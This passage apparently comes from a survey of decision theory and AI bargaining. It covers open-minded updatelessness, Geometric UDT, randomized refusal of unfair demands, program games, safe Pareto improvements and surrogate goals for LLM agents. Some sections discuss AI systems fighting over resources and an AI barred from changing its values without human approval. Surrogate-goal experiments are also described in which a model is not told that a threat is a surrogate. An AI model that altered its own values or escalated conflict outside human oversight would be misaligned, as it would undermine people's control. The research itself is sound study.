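Macé and colleagues call this ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. "Ex ante" means the agent judges its policy from a point of view before the events happen.

Alice's next move depends on her new prior. If she decides that she should have given crazy drivers a 5 percent chance, she still dares, just as a closed-minded driver would. If she decides on 50 percent, daring was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Ordinary updating couldn't have taken her to either prior, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the evidence.

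### How a normal predictor can exploit an open mind

A normal Bob would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. If she is open-minded, he can do better:

1. He foresees that if he swerves, she will never think of crazy drivers, and she will dare.
2. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of them, give them a prior probability of one-half, and swerve.
3. He dares, and she swerves. He gets 0 and she gets −1.

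There may be no crazy drivers at all. Bob only has to do something that makes Alice think of them.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if, for some prior and some type of opponent, it is in the opponent's interest to make the agent aware of something, and the agent then prefers a policy that does worse against that opponent than its old policy would have. Alice meets both conditions, because she gets −1 against a normal Bob when she would otherwise have got 0.

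An agent can avoid this by following the unexploitable version of open-minded updatelessness. Such an agent revises its policy when it becomes aware of new possibilities, unless the revision would make it exploitable, so Alice would always dare.

| Type of agent | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Expected utility if p is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded, or open-minded but unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |
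| Open-minded and ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice's new prior puts p below 1/10, daring is both optimal and unexploitable. If p is above 1/10, giving way is optimal but only daring is unexploitable, so no policy is both.

Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. If Alice thinks she should have given crazy drivers a 50 percent chance, she loses 4 points on average by refusing to be exploited. A driver who had known about crazy drivers from the start, and held the same prior, would also have given way, and normal predictors would have exploited that driver too.

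Kokotajlo doubted that this helps with commitment races. In the comments, he pointed out that agents could race to do strange things to make one another consider new possibilities. An agent that makes a threat no one has thought of can expect an open-minded victim to add the threat to its prior and give in. The authors answered that the victim is no worse off than if it had been aware of such threats all along. Kokotajlo asked why that made the exploitation any less objectionable, since people who give in to ordinary threats can say the same.

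Another argument for open-mindedness is that it gives others a reason to make an agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know about. This seems too optimistic, because an opponent can choose which things to reveal. Bob can make Alice think of crazy drivers while keeping quiet about a possibility that would have led her to stand firm. She would then be more aware, but her policy might be further from the one she would choose if she were aware of everything.

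An open-minded agent might eventually decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computing power, the agent may fear ending up with beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or other agents may treat a closed-minded agent differently. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. The third reason would push Alice back toward committing early, while she is still unaware of a great deal.

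### Choosing a prior in hindsight

All of this depends on the prior Alice decides she should have had. The simplest rule, the principle of indifference, gives every possibility the same probability, so she could assign one-half to crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues call this example unrealistic, and the result does depend on how she divides the possibilities. If she distinguished ten kinds of normal predictor, the same rule would give crazy drivers a probability of 1 in 11, just below the threshold, and she would dare.

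The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a less arbitrary rule, reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it keeps the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses. Suppose Alice thought there was a 75 percent chance that Bob was a normal predictor and a 25 percent chance that he always swerved. If she then realizes he might be a crazy driver and gives that a 20 percent chance, the other two probabilities fall to 60 and 20 percent, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

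But reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Alice could just as well give crazy drivers 2 percent. With these priors, she would give way at 20 percent and dare at 2 percent, so the rule doesn't settle her decision.

The rule can also give the wrong ratios. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew describes a counterexample from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" the same probability, one-half. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If the ratios stay fixed, those two statements must remain equally likely, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing.

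In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks a friend is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. It could be reasonable to give each of the four positions a probability of one-quarter. "Liberal" would then be twice as likely as "conservative", although the two were equally likely before.

Pettigrew examines six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and asks what each implies about awareness growth. The arguments lead to rules ranging from keeping all of one's old probabilities to having no constraints at all. One difficulty is that nobody can plan how to respond to a particular new idea without already having the idea.

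Pettigrew concludes that a prior has authority over a person only as long as she continues to see the world through it. A new idea can make her stop seeing it that way, especially if she realizes that she would have started with different probabilities had she thought of the idea earlier. She may then choose a new prior and update it on all her evidence. An open-minded updateless agent also chooses a new prior, but it doesn't update that prior on the evidence.

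On this view, no rule determines when an agent must stop relying on a prior. Two drivers with the same experiences could differ, one keeping her old prior and the other replacing hers, without either being irrational. Bob couldn't tell whether daring would work without knowing which kind of driver he was facing.

It is also unclear how early a prior the agent should use. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes someone who resolves to become updateless once he is sure it is right, and to use today's prior when he does. When that day comes, he might reflect that at 15 he would have made the same resolution about the prior he had then, if he had known about updatelessness. He could regard his failure to do so as an accident and correct it by using the earlier prior instead.

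### Paying Omega every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extended the case for open-mindedness beyond new ideas. In its example, Omega tosses one coin and returns every week. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks you for $100 each time. If it landed heads, Omega gives you $10,000 each week in which it predicts you would have paid on tails.

An updateless agent that pays once will pay forever, because each week's bet looks just as good when judged from before the toss. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week, particularly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers didn't share this intuition, and one compared the repeated bet to a single mugging with a recurring payment.

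Demski came to think that another of the essay's examples was more persuasive. It resembles the case of No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance that it will end up in Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else. An updateless agent with this prior that finds itself on Earth instead will refuse Omega's original $450 bet if the lizards' reward is worth more than the bet.

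If the chance of Lizard World were one in a million, the reward would have to be worth about $450 million. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior includes many strange possibilities. An updateful agent can dismiss Lizard World once it sees Earth, but an updateless agent must always account for it. A reader objected that other imaginary worlds might punish whatever the lizards reward, cancelling the effect. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the problem but still expected such worlds to influence many of the agent's decisions.

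One remedy Demski considers is Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without bound as t increases. For example, an agent that always used its beliefs from a year earlier would pay Omega for about 52 weeks and then stop. It would lose $5,200 on tails and gain $520,000 on heads.

Demski doesn't endorse this as a requirement of rationality, and it would be risky in Chicken. If Bob threw out his steering wheel and waited more than a year, Alice would treat his commitment as a settled fact and give way.

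The usual objection to any such compromise is that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself alone either, and that one with a broad, ignorant prior might well rewrite itself too. The argument for never updating also assumes that the prior deserves trust, but Demski writes that prior reason "is not the same as 'good reason'."

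The essay supports this with a thought experiment about building an AI. In it, we know exactly what humans value and want the AI to be updateless with respect to the human prior, but we have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. Using the wrong one would be catastrophic, so we would want the AI to find out which is right and then use it, which means updating on this question. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. In the comments, one participant in the original work noted that their version also allowed an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how to choose priors, even if it had thought of no new possibilities.

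The term has since broadened. LessWrong's reference page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, uses it for approaches that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also suggested treating an agent's hypotheses as if they were people negotiating over its policy. Suppose Omega will make the weekly offer five times, using one coin, and you start with $500. The version of you that saw heads and the version that saw tails bargain over how many times to pay and choose the number that maximizes the product of their final wealth.

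| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

They agree to pay twice. An ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times, because that gives the highest average wealth. Under the bargain, they give up $14,850 of that average so that the tails version doesn't end up with nothing.

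This result depends on Demski's assumption that the two versions would each have $0 if they couldn't agree. If they would keep their $500 instead, any payment would leave the tails version worse off, so they would never pay. Demski acknowledged that the tails version has no reason to bargain over this bet alone, and imagined the bet as part of a larger deal.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned the idea into a definite rule. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, in which, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, each party starts by working out the best it could do alone. For the fallback, Demski uses the policy b that an updateful agent would follow. Let Uᵢ(π) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis i is true. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product, over all its hypotheses, of

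Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(b).

Each factor is what a hypothesis gains over the fallback. A variant gives more weight to more probable hypotheses. One reader noted that two losses would multiply to a positive number, so the rule also has to exclude policies that make hypotheses worse off.

Demski's main example is a powerful AI that has to learn whether people value puppies or rainbows. It initially considers both equally likely but can find out within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If people only care about their own world, an updateless AI plans to find out what they value and make that, for an average of 95. Always making rainbows would average 50.

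The trouble comes from values that also apply to other possible worlds, which Demski, following Diffractor, calls "nosy neighbors". For example, people who value puppies in this way also want the AI to make puppies in the world where people value rainbows.

| AI's policy | Value if people want puppies | Value if people want rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
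| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people want | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what people don't want | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI now makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski doesn't want to rule out nosy values, because humans may have them. For instance, someone might care about what happens in a mathematical simulation even if nobody ever runs it.

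Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make what people want, and any policy that does better than this under one hypothesis does worse under the other. The AI therefore keeps the fallback and loses 5 points of average value. If filling the universe with puppies were worth only 1, it would lose 49.5 points, because the fallback would average 50.5 and always making rainbows would average 100.

Bargaining between hypotheses makes a difference when there are gains from trade. Suppose the AI could produce 40 puppies or 100 rainbows in the puppy-loving world, and 100 puppies or 40 rainbows in the rainbow-loving one. If it made what people want in each world, there would be 40 puppies and 40 rainbows in total. Under Geometric UDT, it would make rainbows in the puppy-loving world and puppies in the rainbow-loving one, for a total of 100 each. People in the puppy-loving world would see only rainbows,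 but they would be better off by their own nosy values, which also count puppies in the other world.

The final policy is always the best one according to some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and contrasts it with the "honest" prior, which describes what the agent actually believes. An agent that followed its honest prior could completely ignore people's real values, even after overwhelming evidence of what they were.

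A reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the AI should just make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this is right if the even odds represent what people want, but not if they reflect ignorance of people's actual values. In the latter case, Geometric UDT does better than an updateful AI by those values, whatever they are. But it can do worse than an ordinary updateless AI. If people do want rainbows, the ordinary updateless AI gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100.

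The rule also fails if the set of hypotheses contains even one pair of exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product can never be positive, and the agent has no reason to leave the fallback for a policy that benefits every other hypothesis. If the set is so broad that every possible goal has its opposite, no policy benefits them all. Demski thinks this will be common with machine learning and suggests that the policy may only need to satisfy a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values.

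In Chicken, the rule would turn Alice into a follower. Her updateful fallback is to give way if Bob dares, which gets her −1 whether he is normal or crazy. Always daring would gain her 1 if he is normal but lose her 9 if he is crazy, and the rule doesn't let her accept that loss under the crazy-driver hypothesis, however improbable it is. She could deter Bob only if she grouped the types differently, for example by treating "2 percent of drivers are crazy" as one hypothesis. The protection that keeps the AI from ignoring people's values also keeps Alice from taking the risk needed to deter Bob.

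### Open-mindedness and the trade-off

Soto argued in 2024 that open-minded updatelessness does not remove the basic trade-off, although it helps identify which partial commitments look good given what we currently know about game theory. He noted that others disagreed and that the debate was continuing.

A reply in the comments argued that if an agent knows of specific and weighty enough reasons why staying open-minded could hurt it, open-minded updatelessness itself recommends stopping. If the agent knows of no such reasons, the reply continued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. This is a reasonable defense of open-mindedness as a standard for choosing policies, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. If Alice follows this standard, she still loses a point to every normal predictor who dares in order to change her mind.

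There was a similar argument in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. A commenter wrote that an agent can't have its cake and eat it, and that letting it update only on which prior it endorses wouldn't be safe either, because others could punish it for that too. Demski replied that an agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time, and so "have some cake and eat some too". The commenter answered that the agent still has to accept or refuse each offer, but Demski didn't think this contradicted the proposal.

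They did disagree about what to study next. The commenter thought general theories had little more to offer and wanted researchers to examine which kinds of information are dangerous for people in their actual situations. Demski wanted to keep developing the general theory, gradually making its assumptions more realistic, to learn what kinds of AI people should build.

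## Fair refusal, conditional commitments and fallback agreements, 2004 to 2026

If Alice dares whenever her opponent dares, she deters every opponent who can predict her, but she crashes into any other opponent who dares. She could get much of the same protection from a smaller threat.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is an ultimatum game in which Bob proposes a split of $10 and Alice either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose Alice thinks an even split is fair. If she would accept anything, Bob has an incentive to demand nearly all of the money. If she refuses every demand above $5, Bob will ask for $5 if he knows this, but she gets nothing if he demands $6 regardless.

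Yudkowsky would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. Alice can likewise accept a larger demand of d dollars with a probability just under 5/d.

| Bob demands | Alice accepts just under | Bob averages just under | Alice averages about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
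| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Against a Bob who demands $6 whatever she does, Alice averages $3.33, compared with $4 if she always gave in and nothing if she always refused. Her answer doesn't depend on when Bob chose his demand, so he gains nothing by committing before she does. This is why Yudkowsky thought sensible agents would stay out of commitment races.

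The rule also works in Chicken. If Alice considers mutual swerving fair, she can swerve when Bob swerves and dare slightly more than one time in 20 when he dares. Daring then gives him slightly less than the −0.5 he would get by swerving, so he swerves if he can predict her policy. Against a reckless driver who always dares, she averages about −1.45, much closer to the −1 she would get by always swerving than to the −10 she would get by always daring.

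As with any randomized policy, these odds deter Bob only if he can't foresee the result of Alice's draw. Alice also has to know roughly what each outcome is worth to him and account for how other players respond to him. Her refusals leave him almost indifferent to demanding $6, so if he can't tell her apart from players who accept everything, even a few of them make the demand profitable. If one player in ten accepted everything, she would have to lower her acceptance rate from 83 to 81 percent. If half did, she could accept only two times in three.

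### When both sides think they are being fair

The rule developed from an idea in Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the other, provided its opponent cooperates in all four. The opponent would get 9 points, and the agent making the offer would get 14.

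Yudkowsky thought the opponent should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise it would receive only offers like this. But it could safely accept a deal that gave it 10 and the other agent 11. The other agent would get less than the 12 it could have had from the fair deal, so it would have no reason to overstate what it considers its fair share. Yudkowsky's principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

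Suppose Alice and Bob each sincerely believe that their fair share of the $10 is $6. If Bob demands $6, Alice accepts with a probability just under 2/3, so that he averages slightly less than the $4 she thinks he deserves. He responds to her demands in the same way, so whoever makes the demand, both get nothing about a third of the time. Bob could get a certain $4 by offering Alice $6, but that would reward a claim he considers unfair.

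The loss depends on how far apart the two players are. If each claimed $5.50, they would waste about 18 percent of the money, and if each claimed $7, about 57 percent. If both always refused to accept less than they claimed, they would waste all of it. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which went to war over about 5 percent of a resource, would fight only about 7 percent of the time if they followed this rule.

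Neither player has to be greedy for this to happen. Let Alice's utility come first, and suppose that the possible agreements fill a region with corners at (0,1), (0.5,1) and (1,0), along with (0,0), which is what they get without a deal. Between (0.5,1) and (1,0), every extra 0.1 for Alice costs Bob 0.2. The two standards of fairness that divided Kokotajlo's AI systems disagree here too:

- The Nash solution maximizes the product x(2 − 2x), where x is Alice's utility on the sloping edge and 2 − 2x is Bob's. The result is (0.5, 1).
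- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal fractions of their maximum, which is 1 for both, so x = 2 − 2x. The result is (2/3, 2/3).

Neither standard is clearly wrong. If no agreement could give Alice more than 0.5, both would select (0.5, 1), since each player would then get the most they could. When agreements that are better for Alice are added, a supporter of the Nash solution can argue that the extra options don't matter if the players would pass them over anyway. A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that Alice should get more because her best possible result has doubled.

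Suppose Bob insists on the Nash solution and Alice on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If Bob demands 1, Alice accepts just under two-thirds of the time, and she averages about 0.33 while he averages 0.67. If Alice makes the demand instead, Bob accepts just under three-quarters of the time, and each averages about 0.5.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each player the share that the other considers fair for them. Alice would get 0.5 and Bob 0.67, which is at least as good for both as either result of random refusal. But a player's opinion about fairness would then affect only the other player's payoff, so Bob could understate Alice's fair share, or threaten to, without losing anything himself. Another commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, where a player who demands more than the other considers fair loses at least a little. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized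 the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

### Exploiters who are just as firm

Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could have a nearly absolute constraint against being exploited. DiGiovanni objected that this protects the AI only if potential exploiters respond to incentives. An exploiter may conclude that it will lose bargaining power if it compromises whenever others stand firm, and so adopt its own constraint against accepting a fair split. Each side's constraint works only if the other side adapts to it.

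Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. But he agreed that such an agent could still suffer badly if its opponents had already committed to hurting anyone who refused. An agent that cares only about consequences should therefore be firm only if it expects to meet few such opponents. Kokotajlo also thought that firmness would make them rarer, since bullying benefits the bully when most victims give in but leads to damaging fights when most refuse. DiGiovanni agreed that these commitments would probably be rare, but added that an opponent might make one because it expected to benefit, and that doing so wouldn't be obviously foolish.

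Random refusal limits the damage from such an opponent but doesn't eliminate it. If each driver lost 100 points in a crash instead of 10, Alice could deter Bob by daring about one time in 200 instead of one in 20, so her average loss from crashes would stay the same. But if she lost 1,000 points in a crash and he lost only 10, she would still have to dare one time in 20, and she would lose about 50 points on average against a reckless Bob.

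### Programs that can read each other

Alice could set more precise conditions if she could inspect how Bob makes his decisions. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied these games in 2004, although the economist Preston McAfee had described one of the key programs 20 years earlier.

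McAfee's program plays the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if the other program is identical to itself and defecting otherwise. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 1. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, both get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 2, so he has no reason to switch. Alice has committed, without waiting for Bob to act, to a rule that rewards him for adopting the same rule. If she had committed to cooperating whatever he did, he could have taken advantage of her by defecting.

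Requiring identical code is fragile, because two programs that behave the same way may differ by a space or a variable name. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead constructed programs that try to prove how their opponents will act. The simplest cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, a theorem in logic guarantees that each finds the proof it needs. These programs can cooperate with others whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects against them.

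Programs can also make mutual swerving an equilibrium in Chicken. If Alice's program swerves against a copy of itself and dares against anything else, Bob gets −0.5 by submitting the same program and at best −1 by submitting another. But Alice could also submit a program that always dares, and Bob's best response would then be a program that swerves. According to results called folk theorems, a program game has an equilibrium for every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Each driver in Chicken can guarantee −1 by swerving, so in some equilibria the drivers use a shared random signal and crash about once in 19 games, for an average payoff of −1 each.

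Alice and Bob still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, if each expects the other to swerve, neither sees the coin toss as an improvement. With the payoffs used here, Alice would rather dare than toss the coin if she thinks there is less than a 5 percent chance that Bob will dare. Even if she thinks the chance is higher, she has a reason to pretend otherwise to get a better deal.

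Reading each other's programs doesn't prevent this kind of clash, because the players choose their programs before they can read them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting:

| What the assistants pick | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
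| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Alice thinks Bob will probably submit a program that picks slot 2 unless the other program always picks slot 1, in which case it picks slot 1 too. That would be a sensible choice for him, since it takes advantage of opponents who yield and avoids a clash with those who won't. Her best response is a program that always picks slot 1. Bob believes the same about her with the slots reversed, so he submits a program that always picks slot 2. The programs pick different slots, and both players get 0.

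### Making a clash less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for agreements that players could accept without first agreeing on who would have won. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies, the payoffs are as follows:

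| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither representative sends an army, the payoffs are the same except that conflicting demands give each country 1 instead of −3, because they don't lead to war. But a country without an army loses 5 to one with an army, so both representatives will send armies.

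The two parliaments can improve on this by forbidding their representatives to send armies and telling them to treat conflicting demands as though these were still worth −3 to each country. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since otherwise one side could send an army and win.

The representatives face the same choice as before, with the same numbers, so they should make the same demands. If one country would have given way under the original instructions, it still gives way. If both would have demanded the desert and gone to war, both now make their demands without armies, and each country gets 1. Nobody has to know how likely war was. In the equilibrium where each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

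Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G, and let u be the list of payoffs to the original players. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player with certainty, and not merely on average. The argument for the desert relies on two assumptions. Representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

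The arrangement depends on the representatives still acting as if a clash were a disaster. Suppose Alice and Bob instead installed brakes that turned every crash in Chicken into mutual swerving. Daring would then be worth 0 if the other driver swerved and −0.5 if the other dared, while swerving would be worth −0.5 or −1. Both would therefore always dare and get −0.5. That is better than a crash but worse than winning, so a driver who would otherwise have won might not agree to the brakes.

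Players can sometimes find a safe improvement without changing anyone's goals. In a version of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, the payoffs are −9 each for a crash, 3 each for mutual swerving, and 5 and 1 when one driver dares and the other swerves. The second driver also has an action called Concede, which she would never choose because it gives her 0 and the first driver 8. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they do:

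| What the slips show | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first driver dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays her 3 |
| Only the second driver dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays her 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays her 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |

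Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This leaves the drivers' incentives unchanged, so they should write on the slips what they would otherwise have done, and neither can end up worse off. They still crash sometimes, because a milder penalty would change how they play. The improvement is possible because conceding creates 8 points to share, more than any other outcome. No agreement of this kind can help in the Chicken game used so far, because three of its four outcomes already give the drivers the largest total available, and making only the crash milder would change their incentives.

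Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, safe improvements were much more common and more valuable with payments than with earlier methods. They also considered contracts with outsiders in which the payments depend on the slips. Such contracts make an improvement possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), studied improvements that rely on promises others can check only afterwards.

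### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes what an agent cares about so that threats against it do less harm. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob has an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless he leaves the local market. Before any threat is made, Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent has to care about preventing this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements.

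Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and his agent gives in to such threats 60 percent of the time.

| | Alice threatens to run advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob leaves the market | 60% | 60% |
| Alice's average spending on carrying out the threat | $40 | $40 |
| Bob's average loss from carried-out threats | $400 | $0 |

Alice is just as likely to get what she wants, and at the same cost, so she has no reason to object. Bob gives in as often as before but saves $400 on average. A policy of never giving in would hurt Alice and might lead her to run the advertisements. Bob could also pay her to leave him alone, but then he would have to work out how much her threat was worth.

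If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice is also indifferent between them and might still threaten to run the advertisements. Bob can address this by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about advertisements, but if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, this makes her more likely to run them. And if she suspects that the agent doesn't really care about her burning money, she will go back to threatening what Bob cares about.

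Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both the same way. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked much less well than training the model on examples or using three separate prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and one to respond to the rewritten version.

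In the method with three prompts, the model is never told that it is responding to a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model told this might refuse, because it could infer that no real harm would follow. This method also had the fewest side effects on models' behavior in other situations. Besides a model that responds in the right way, Bob needs Alice to be able to verify that it does.

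### When players would accept a fallback

A safe improvement makes everyone better off if everyone uses it, but Alice may worry that her willingness to use one will encourage Bob to demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied this with programs that can renegotiate. Such a program contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates.
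2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. If the outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement.
4. Otherwise it follows its default.

In the scheduling example, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, which would give each player 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that Alice loses nothing by using some program of this kind, as long as she is sure that Bob won't punish her for it, meaning that if the two programs don't renegotiate, his program treats hers just as it would have treated her default.

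Alice and Bob could still disagree about which improvement to use, for example if Alice held out for slot 1 and Bob for slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each player does at least as well by accepting improvements that guarantee both players at least the worst payoff they would each get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse.

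In the scheduling example, the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each player. In Chicken it is −1, so a driver who clashes with another does no worse than if she had given way completely. Alice would not want to offer Bob more, because a better fallback would give him a reason to hold out for it. The guarantee helps if conflict is worse than surrender, but not in a dispute over $10, where someone who surrenders completely gets nothing anyway.

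The Chicken example also shows how a fallback can go wrong. If both drivers can count on getting −1 instead of −10 when they clash, Bob gets 0 from daring and −0.5 from swerving if Alice swerves, and −1 either way if she dares, so he has no reason to swerve. If Alice reasons the same way, both dare and get −1, although they might otherwise have swerved and got −0.5 each. She should therefore offer the fallback only if Bob's demand is the one he would have made without it.

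DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, Bob makes the same demand whether or not Alice agrees to the fallback. Under foreknowledge independence, he makes the demand he would have made if he had known beforehand that she wouldn't agree. Suppose Bob demands 60 percent in either case because he expects Alice to agree, but would have demanded 50 percent had he known she wouldn't. He satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether players need to insist on the stricter condition.

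This condition gives Alice reason to believe that Bob won't punish her for offering a fallback, because he would disqualify himself from receiving it if he demanded more from players who offer one. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this argument assumes players have detailed information about each other, and that the 2024 method needs revision because it offers some fallbacks unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The 2024 results also assume that players choose their programs independently and can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

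Surrogate goals may need less verification, since Alice might only have to check what Bob's agent cares about. But they may work only if Bob adopts them before he makes any other bargaining commitments. If he decided on his demands while expecting to adopt a surrogate goal later, he would know that Alice's threats would not hurt him and might demand too much.

An early commitment can also rule out a fallback. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If no humans were left to approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would prevent a disastrous conflict.

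### Bargaining in stages

In June 2026, DiGiovanni published a more general model of bargaining between AI systems that assumes less about how they make commitments. The model has two phases, separated by the time T at which each agent knows which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its plan for failure, which may be to walk away or to fight.

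Most of the strategy comes before T. An agent can commit to part of a program and leave the rest open. For example, Alice could rule out accepting less than half, or hand her remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, and settle the details after she has learned more. This lets her start influencing Bob without choosing a complete policy while she knows very little. She can also use the time to think, or to develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

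An agent can also choose when to learn about the other's commitments. Suppose Alice plans to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet prove this to Bob. In the meantime, he might commit to a large demand, hoping that she will adapt to it. She can discourage this by refusing to learn about his commitments until her own is ready. But he may do the same, and they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible. Delays in verification carry a similar risk. If each agent can bind a successor to demand 60 percent before the other can check, both may do so.

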